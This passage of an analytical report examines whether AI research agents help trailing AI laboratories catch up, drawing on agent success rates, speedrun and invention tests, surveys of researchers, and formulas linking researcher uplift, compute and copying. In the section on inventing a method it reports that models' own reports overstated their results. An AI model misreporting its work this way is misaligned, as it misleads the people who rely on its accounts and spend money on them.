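| How quickly do mistakes show? | Within minutes, as when faster code must give the same output | After months, as when a choice of data fails only in a much larger model |
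| Who decides what a good result is? | Someone has already specified the experiment and the measure | The user has to choose what to study and how to judge it |
| How much local knowledge does it need? | Little, as with a self-contained program | A lot, as when an odd result makes sense only in light of earlier runs |

These questions apply to tasks rather than whole jobs, because one project usually contains both kinds of task. Suppose a team wants to make training cheaper. Rewriting slow code to produce the same output faster has most of the features in the middle column, so a less experienced engineer with a good model might nearly match an expert. Deciding whether a shortcut that worked in a small model will also work in one a hundred times larger has most of the features in the right-hand column. The expert's advantage is likely to remain in that task, and it could grow if agents produce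 many more shortcuts to choose from.

Tasks can also move between the columns. Better models bring more answers up to an expert's standard, and a laboratory can find mistakes sooner by building good tests. Once a secret method is published, later models can learn it. The effect also depends on the user. Even on a task that favours levelling, an overconfident engineer may override a correct answer.

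## What AI agents contribute to AI research, and which researchers gain

A trailing laboratory may lack engineers who can get experiments to run, researchers who know which experiments are worth running, or both. Agents could make up for missing engineers but still leave the laboratory dependent on its own researchers to choose the experiments. Whether agents help it catch up therefore depends on which parts of AI research they can do without an expert's help.

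### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

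| Task | March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (1 August to 18 October) |
| Writing code to run models for users | Not given | 25% (1 August to 18 October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March may not come from better agents alone. The figures understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, but overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents do well. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks were probably often the more open-ended ones, so success rates calculated this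 way may overstate how often agents succeed in research as a whole.

Agents did much better at monitoring training runs, which takes some judgment, than at writing code to run models, so the division between execution and judgment is only a rough guide to what agents can do. This may be because an agent can compare a training run with many earlier ones, while code that serves users has to be fast on particular chips and fit into a large existing system.

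Agents complete some of the remaining tasks with human help. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The user's skill probably matters most when an agent needs this help, as it seemed to when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble.

Suppose two teams each give an agent 100 tasks, and it completes 35 without help. The stronger team helps it complete 35 more and the weaker team 15 more, for totals of 70 and 50. Now suppose a better agent completes 80 without help, and each team helps it complete the same share of the remaining tasks as before. The totals become about 91 and 85, so the gap falls from 20 tasks to about 6. Better agents could therefore level skill differences on a fixed set of tasks even if weaker teams got no better at helping the agents.

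The example assumes that both teams give equally good instructions. OpenAI's researchers know the company's code and have had months of practice with agents, so a less experienced team's agents might complete fewer tasks without help.

### Replacing help from colleagues

Agents now seem to provide some of the help that OpenAI's researchers used to get from other staff. OpenAI reports that attendance at office hours has fallen, and that one team has stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they have not moved to another channel run by people. Staff say that agents are very good at finding faults in the company's research systems.

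AI agents that can diagnose crashed experiments could help a trailing laboratory. A small one may have only a few people who can do this, and everyone else has to wait for them. An agent can find much of what it needs in the laboratory's own code and error messages, so it does not need a competitor's secret methods. The leading laboratory also benefits, because its experts can do other work, but it probably had more experts already.

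OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of agents, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

### Improving a known score

Other researchers have given agents a whole problem to solve alone. The agents do best when they have a score to improve and can check it after every attempt. Such problems mainly test execution, although the agent also has to decide what to try next.

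Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a task of this kind. In the nanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power and software for training AI, asked agents to improve the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model as it learns. The agents started from a score of 3,290, where lower is better, and the human record was 2,600. By August 2026, when some runs were still going, the best agent had reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting score and the human record.

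| Model | Gap closed in 24 hours | Gap closed at best | Length of best run | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days | 811 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days | 292 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 22% | 46% | 5.1 days | 713 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days | 963 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 12% | 12%, unfinished | 1.1 days | 189 |

The runs lasted different lengths of time, so it isn't fair to compare their best results. Fable 5 still led after 24 hours, but by much less.

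GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the gap, so the number of experiments does not explain the ranking. A laboratory therefore can't rely on making up for a weaker model by running it more often, which supports the view that access to the best model matters.

The results are also somewhat encouraging for trailing developers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. With different software for running the agent, Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap, nearly as much as Opus 5. A developer with a model this good could use it for this kind of work instead of buying a competitor's.

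### Inventing a method

Agents have done much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The models had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 had achieved 2%.

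Fable 5 had been the best of 18 models on the speedrun, so doing well on a known metric does not guarantee doing well at invention. The test had only one method to match, so the difference between the two models may mean little. The models' reports also overstated their results, and a team that could not recognize this might have spent far more money on the idea.

Owen also tested two newer models whose knowledge already included the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task. Trailing laboratories do much of their catching up by copying. If agents are good at execution and poor at invention, they should help most with published methods, which a trailing laboratory can then build and test cheaply. But the newer models' results suggest that knowledge of a method is not always enough to reproduce its benefit.

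### Answering an open research question

In the speedrun and in Epoch AI's test, the agents were given a specific thing to improve. In much research, researchers must also decide what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

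One question was about the "personas" that language models can adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a type of model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data that no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for clearer writing.

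The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The table sorts the agents' work roughly by Epoch AI's six phases of research.

| Phase | What went well | What went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Tried several directions at first | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours |
| Design | Proposed ideas much like the authors' own first ones | Tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
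| Build | Wrote all the code, with a script to reproduce the results | Left the code badly organised |
| Run | Ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines | Left more than half of the money for the model unspent |
| Analyze | Caught an error in the statistics of a surprising result | Presented weak negative results as firm findings |
| Communicate | Produced complete, typeset papers | Wrote unclearly and exceeded the page limit |

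The agents did the engineering better than expected. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Eleven answered a question about errors, and nine of those expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the agents solved every technical problem except the bug.

The agents did badly at interpreting their results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

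A larger budget would probably not have helped, since the agents didn't spend the one they had. This counts against the view that spending decides which laboratory gains, at least for work of this kind. A rich laboratory can buy more attempts, but someone still has to notice when an agent drops a good idea because of a bad test.

The agents could ask a second agent to review their drafts and could use three outside AI reviewing tools. These reviews included many of the problems that the human authors later found. However, the most serious problems appeared in a long list with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. A researcher who could pick out the one criticism that mattered might have saved the project, while a less experienced researcher with the same list might have made the same mistake as the agents.

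Better use of AI reviewers could also make this kind of expertise less important. If an AI reviewer can reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether AI reviewers can do this because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The experiment has other weaknesses. It covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the best current agents may do better. Most importantly for a trailing laboratory, the agents worked alone, so the result doesn't show how much an average or excellent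 researcher could have achieved with them.

METR's latest tests of publicly available models suggest the same weakness in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time people take to do it, and added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

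A likely reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder when success has no precise definition or takes months to judge, as in choosing a research direction.

### How much AI progress needs invention

These tests don't show whether agents will help leading or trailing laboratories more, because nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on each kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty. Progress might come mostly from thousands of small improvements that a computer can check, or it might depend on a few ideas that agents can't yet produce.

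Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the experiment, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that measurable improvements will be fast but limited. For example, companies already use agents to make existing AI systems cheaper and faster to run, because it is easy to tell whether a change has worked. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this to produce broad, self-sustaining progress. They disclose that they are known for a particular position in this debate and that they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

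If AI progress requires more than small measurable improvements, people with good research judgment will remain scarce, and laboratories that employ many of them will gain most from agents. Expertise will matter less if such improvements are enough. A trailing laboratory with a strong model could then make many of these improvements itself, but would be competing with laboratories that have newer models and more chips.

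### What scientists use AI for

A few studies have looked at researchers themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages, so most of this use was not for running experiments.

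The scientists often asked ChatGPT for ideas when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. This fits the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the agents' first ideas were good and their later choices were bad.

On average, scientists asked ChatGPT for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests for help carrying out research. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. ChatGPT may have made more mistakes on harder requests, or scientists may have taken more care with them. Either way, the harder requests took more of the scientist's own effort, and someone without the expertise might not have known what to ask next.

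The study measured how scientists used ChatGPT, not how much their research improved. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and people who expect a tool to be useful are more likely to sign up for it.

### What technical workers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much they gained from AI. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months.

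The survey separated speed from value. Speed is how much faster people do their tasks with AI, and value is how much more useful their work is to them, their team or their managers. The two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days. That is a large gain in speed, but a small gain in value if the display hardly matters to the project.

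The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in three ways, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

People reported larger gains in value if they used AI more, had used it for longer, worked at start-ups, or used Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding agents. This could mean that practice with AI increases its value, which would help trailing laboratories because their staff can practise too. But people who get more out of AI for other reasons will also choose to use it more. None of these characteristics measures research skill, so the differences don't show whether stronger or weaker researchers gained more.

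METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR thinks this is most likely because they knew about its earlier trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

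Self-reports could be especially misleading about who gains more, because people have to imagine what they would have done without AI. A beginner might imagine struggling alone for two weeks, when they would have asked a colleague after an hour. An expert can usually make a better guess. Beginners may also count code as finished when it contains mistakes that an expert would have noticed. If so, a survey would show AI helping beginners more even if the real gains were equal.

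### How to compare less and more experienced researchers

None of these studies compares how much AI helps less experienced AI researchers with how much it helps experts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes fairly close and suggests how to do it. Participants all worked on the same problem, speeding up a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and allowed them eight hours of active work.

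Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small-scale test of the method, and the task was to make a program faster, which is easy to measure. But the result suggests that a laboratory with a slightly older model could be at a real disadvantage in everyday engineering, however skilled its staff are.

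The design should avoid several problems from METR's second trial of developers, because everyone works with AI on the same task and only their active time counts.

To test for levelling, researchers could use the same design with two groups, one of people who have helped to train a frontier model and one of people with a few years' experience in machine learning but none at the frontier, like many staff at a trailing laboratory. Complete beginners would be easier to find, but few trailing laboratories employ them as researchers.

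Each person would do two similar tasks, one with a current model and one with a much older one, in random order. Everyone would have the same computing power, so that the trial measured skill and not spending. The main result would be:

difference in gains = (L₁ − L₀) − (E₁ − E₀)

Here L₁ and L₀ are the less experienced group's average scores with the newer and older models, and E₁ and E₀ are the experts' average scores. A positive result would mean that the less experienced group gained more points from the newer model than the experts did, and a negative result would mean the reverse. Researchers should also report the ratio of the two groups' scores.

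A trial that used only tasks like METR's would probably favour a finding of levelling, since participants would know what to improve and could check their progress. The trial should therefore also include some open questions like those that Kirgis and colleagues used. Experts would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them or which model they used. If AI levelled skill differences on the engineering tasks but helped experts more on the open questions, the results would fit most of the evidence so far.

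The trial would have to be fairly large. In Argentina, the less-educated group gained about 0.4 standard deviations more from AI than the more-educated group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the trial would need about 196 people, 98 in each group. This assumes the usual standard of statistical significance and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores on the two tasks. If each person did only one task, the trial would need about 784 people.

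If each task took eight hours and participants earned $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial, wages for 196 people would come to about $470,000 for one pair of tasks. Adding a pair of open questions would at least double that. This is a small sum for a large AI developer, about what one median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost over ten months at list prices. Recruiting participants would be harder than paying them, because few people have trained a frontier model and their employers might not let them take part. A leading developer could avoid this problem by running the trial on its own staff and comparing new recruits with experienced researchers, although all of them would have passed the same hiring process.

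Even a good eight-hour trial is too short to show whether someone would abandon a bad idea after a month. Such decisions matter to laboratories, and they may be where an expert's main advantage lies. Researchers could test this with less effort than a longer trial by showing both groups the records of real projects, up to the point where the team had to decide whether to continue, and asking participants what they would do.

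The trial would also need repeating as models improve. In a 2025 study of laboratory biology, AI did not raise beginners' performance. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The beginners may also have lacked practical skills that no text can teach. A trial in AI research should keep its transcripts too, so that if the less experienced group gains little, researchers can tell whether the model was wrong or people failed to use a correct answer.

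## How gains to researchers change the gap between laboratories

A trailing laboratory might fall further behind even if a good trial found that AI raises its researchers' output more than that of a leading laboratory's researchers. Its progress also depends on its computing power and on how much it can copy from others. A few simple formulas can roughly estimate how much each of these matters. They need a starting figure for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's output.

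### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

One estimate of how much AI increases researchers' productivity starts from code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as they did in 2024.

Research also involves reading, thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the difference with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

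research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of research time that went on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and changes nothing else, then:

researcher uplift = *M*^β

Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa had asked. Uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The result depends heavily on β. Uplift would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30% of research time, and 4.3 if it had taken 70%.

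The formula also includes an assumption about how well extra code can replace other work, such as coming up with ideas to test. Kwa varied this assumption widely, and uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. It changed so little because researchers can choose how to spend their time. If extra code were of little use to them, they would spend less time coding. They would then have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, which would free a lot of time for other work. If extra code were very useful, they would spend more time coding, and would only need to code about five times as fast to produce the same amount.

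The estimate is less reliable if the new code is worse than the old, for example because AI uses more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (margin of error 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, the real increase is 4.4 times and uplift is about 2.1. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, and output per person more than tripled between then and the second quarter of 2026.

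People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one check. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks such problems could undermine the estimate. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

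Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an analysis of work on OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI similarly argues that without AI, engineers would have built less rather than written all the same code by hand. A calculation based on output therefore gives an upper bound on the time saved.

Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made everything else 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing these points, Kwa settled on about 2.5.

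This is an average for Anthropic, a leading company, so it doesn't show which of its researchers gained most. There seems to be no similar estimate for a trailing laboratory, so any comparison between Anthropic and a trailing laboratory has to assume at least one of the numbers.

### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their output does not double a laboratory's pace. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rough formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by an AI safety organisation:

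R&D speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

Compute growth is the factor by which the laboratory's compute for experiments increases. If uplift and compute both double, research goes twice as fast. If uplift is 2.83 and compute stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress, even if its researchers were producing more than twice as much.

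The formula covers only research into better methods. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs. Making this research 1.77 times as fast would therefore make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgment. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 for researchers and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible, and trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. There is little data to narrow down the exponents. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily laboratories can replace compute with research labour, but its data cover only four laboratories and end in 2024. If researchers can hardly make up for missing compute, a laboratory short of chips will gain less from AI assistance than Greenblatt's formula suggests.

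### Two laboratories with different gains

Greenblatt's formula describes how a single laboratory's pace changes. Extending it to compare two laboratories assumes that they differ only in researcher uplift and compute.

Suppose that AI levels skill differences strongly, so that uplift is 2.83 at the trailing laboratory and 2.0 at the leading one. Neither gets more compute. The trailing laboratory's researchers have gained 41% on the leader's, but its pace has gained much less:

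trailing laboratory: 2.83^0.55 = 1.77

leading laboratory: 2.0^0.55 = 1.46

change in relative pace: 1.77 ÷ 1.46 = 1.21

The trailing laboratory's pace rises by only 21% relative to the leader's. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, which better researchers do not speed up, the relative gain in overall progress is about 16%.

Now suppose that the leader has ten times as much compute. To match its pace, the trailing laboratory would need enough extra research labour to satisfy:

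(extra labour)^0.55 = 10^0.45

The trailing laboratory would need about 6.6 times as much effective labour as the leader, where effective labour is the number of researchers multiplied by their uplift. If both laboratories had the same number of researchers and the leader's uplift was 2.0, the trailing laboratory's uplift would have to be about 13. No study of workers suggests a difference that large.

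Both results change a good deal with the exponents:

| Exponents for labour and compute | Gain in relative pace from uplift of 2.83 against 2.0 | Labour needed to match ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 27% | 2.7 times |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 21% | 6.6 times |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 11% | 215 times |

The last figure is far outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula, but it shows how hopeless the task becomes if research depends mainly on compute.

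With the same researchers and a tenth of the leader's compute, the trailing laboratory would move at 35% of the leader's pace. The levelling in the first case would raise this to 43%, but the leader would still be moving more than twice as fast.

To get 6.6 times the effective labour by hiring alone, the trailing laboratory would need well over 6.6 times as many people. The formula treats uplift as everyone working faster, and Greenblatt thinks that multiplying the number of staff by the same factor is much less useful, because more people have to divide up the work and coordinate.

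The first case also assumes that differences in uplift come from the researchers. They could come from the models instead, since a leader can use its newest model before selling it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the ECI has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. That estimate describes change over time. If it also held between laboratories, a leader whose staff used a model two to four points better than the trailing laboratory's would cancel the whole advantage from levelling. Two points would be enough if the 9% refers to the pace of research, and four would be needed if it refers to what researchers produce.

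Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips if the effect, which they think has been growing, reached 15% per point. Above that level, a leader's better model would help it build the next one fast enough for its lead to keep growing, unless the trailing laboratory could use or copy the same models.

### A wider gap with a shorter lag

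A trailing developer can appear to be catching up on one measure while it falls behind on another. In an invented example, two developers each advance 12 points a year on a capability scale and are 6 points apart, so the trailing developer is six months behind. AI then doubles the leader's pace to 24 points a year and multiplies the trailing developer's by 1.8, to 21.6.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
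|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 6 | 30 | 54 | 78 |
| Trailing developer's score | 0 | 21.6 | 43.2 | 64.8 |
| Capability gap, in points | 6 | 8.4 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Time lag, in months | 6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

After a year, the gap between the leader and the trailing developer has grown from 6 points to 8.4. But the lag, meaning the time since the leader passed the trailing developer's current level, has fallen from 6 months to 4.2 because the leader now improves faster.

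The lag reaches its lowest point after about three months, then grows, and is back at six months after two and a half years. A falling lag soon after AI speeds everyone up is therefore not good evidence that the trailing developer will catch up. To close the gap, it has to gain more points per year than the leader.

The gap in points can also shrink while the lag in time grows. If the leader slowed from 12 points a year to 6 and the trailing developer slowed from 12 to 8, the gap would fall from 6 points to 4 in the first year, while the lag would rise from six months to eight.

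Someone choosing between two models today cares about how much their abilities differ. A government that wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will spread cares more about the time lag between laboratories. A report that AI is "narrowing the gap" could be true by one measure and false by the other.

### How copying changes the result

The example treats each developer's pace as independent of the other's, but trailing developers learn from leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this in a model of two countries developing AI. The follower advances through its own research, at pace *a*, and also by copying, which closes a share *δ* of the gap in each period. If the leader advances at a steady pace *ν*, then:

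change in gap = *ν* − *a* − *δ* × gap

The gap therefore moves towards (*ν* − *a*) ÷ *δ* and stays there. A follower that is far behind gains on the leader because it has a lot to copy, but it has less left to copy as it gets closer. The follower can overtake the leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

The next table applies this to invented numbers. A copying rate of 1 means copying adds points at a yearly rate equal to the gap. The leader's pace and the follower's own research are in points per year.

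| | Leader's pace | Follower's own research | Copying rate | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 points | 6 months |
| AI doubles the pace of research at both | 24 | 12 | 1 | 12 points | 6 months |
| AI helps the follower's research more | 24 | 14.4 | 1 | 9.6 points | 4.8 months |
| AI also doubles the rate of copying | 24 | 14.4 | 2 | 4.8 points | 2.4 months |

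In the third row, AI multiplies the follower's own research by 2.4 and the leader's by only 2, so its effect is levelling in percentage terms. The gap still ends up wider than before AI, because the leader's pace rises by 12 points a year and the follower's own research by only 8.4. This time the lag stays shorter permanently, because copying keeps the follower from falling further and further behind.

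Faster copying makes much more difference than faster research, halving both the gap and the lag in the last row. In the tests described earlier, agents were better at carrying out known kinds of work than at inventing methods. If agents mainly speed up rebuilding what others have built, they could help a trailing laboratory catch up even if its researchers were no better at using them than the leader's.

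Gan's figures suggest that copying is important, though they rest on assumptions. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. This implies that about 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying at first, when the gap is widest. In a simpler version of the calculation, which also assumes twelve months to catch up, the share is 94% if the follower starts four months behind and 58% if it starts eight months behind. If 81% is about right, a 41% increase in the follower's own research would raise its total pace by only about 8%.

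A leading laboratory can slow copying by keeping its methods secret or restricting access to its models. A follower therefore has less control over how fast it can copy than over how well its own researchers use AI.

### Gains that help both sides

A trailing laboratory can try to make up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), this works only if the efficiency gain helps the trailing laboratory more than its rival. If a new training method doubles what every laboratory can do with its chips, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute can still do only a tenth as much.

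The gaps between laboratories are often that large. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI considers three ways such developers might make up the difference.

Trailing laboratories could invent better methods. They have a strong reason to look for savings because they are short of compute, and a risky idea costs less to try in a small training run than in a huge one. But richer laboratories can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Some inventions, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save proportionally more compute in larger models. Epoch AI therefore thinks invention is more likely to favour the leaders.

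Copying methods takes fewer resources than inventing them, but leading laboratories can copy too, especially from developers that publish their models. Copying also takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

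Distillation fits the condition best, because a weaker model can learn more from a stronger model's outputs than the other way around. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, but not tenfold. It may help research less than this suggests, because it mainly saves compute on training, and laboratories use most of their compute for experiments.

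Likewise, AI assistance changes laboratories' relative pace only if it raises researchers' output by a larger factor at some laboratories than at others. Levelling would favour trailing laboratories, while returns to expertise would favour leading ones. Epoch AI expects that AI-assisted research could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same, because leading companies can run more copies of the best models.

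But meeting the condition is not enough for the trailing laboratory to catch up. In the worked cases above, its pace was still less than half the leader's after levelling.

### Why a tenfold difference in compute may matter less over time

A trailing laboratory may not need to match the leader's compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that each further increase in compute improves a model less, so cheaply trained "meek" models eventually come close to the best ones.

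They measure a model by its loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text. As compute *C* grows, loss falls towards a minimum that no model can beat:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above that minimum. This reduces a remaining loss of 1.0 by 0.30, but a remaining loss of 0.1 by only 0.03. The richer laboratory still has the better model, but its lead shrinks as both laboratories' losses approach the minimum.

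Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending starts there and grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, better chips and methods together make each dollar go about 3.9 times as far every year. Their equations imply that the difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after just over three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, even though the difference in spending keeps growing.

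If this is right, trailing developers could catch up on some measures even if AI assistance does not level skill differences, as long as compute keeps getting cheaper and useful methods keep spreading.

The conclusion depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by three of the same researchers, proves that developers with different budgets must converge on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100. On many measures without a maximum, the gap persists or grows. These include any scale that rises with the logarithm of compute, as the ECI roughly does. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points on such a scale, so the gap keeps growing if the leader's compute grows faster than the trailing developer's.

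A small difference on one measure can be a large one on another. On a 100-step task that requires every step to be right, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right succeeds 90% of the time. Long research projects are more like the 100-step task than like a single step, so a trailing laboratory could nearly match a leader on ordinary benchmarks and still have much less useful research agents.

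The argument also depends on better methods reaching everyone, although a leading developer may keep some secret. Fogelson and colleagues think laboratories would still converge as long as some progress is shared, but more slowly, and leaders could pull further ahead first. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that the argument holds when models learn by trial and error or from AI-written text, because such models can learn skills that human text doesn't contain. Their data on real models was sparse, and when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

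Developers seem to improve most where they are weakest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that new models made larger gains in the capabilities where a developer's previous model had lagged behind its rivals. This could be due to diminishing returns or a decision to work on known weaknesses, and part of it may be regression to the mean.

### Limits on running research in parallel

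Adding more agents may also bring diminishing returns. Two teams that do the same research produce little more than one team would, because a second copy of an idea has almost no value. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a field can usefully employ only a limited number of researchers, human or AI, at any moment.

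This limit has two main causes. First, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and each training run consists of steps that must happen in order. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't remove the waiting. Second, agents have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. This is harder when they are all copies of one model, because they tend to share biases.

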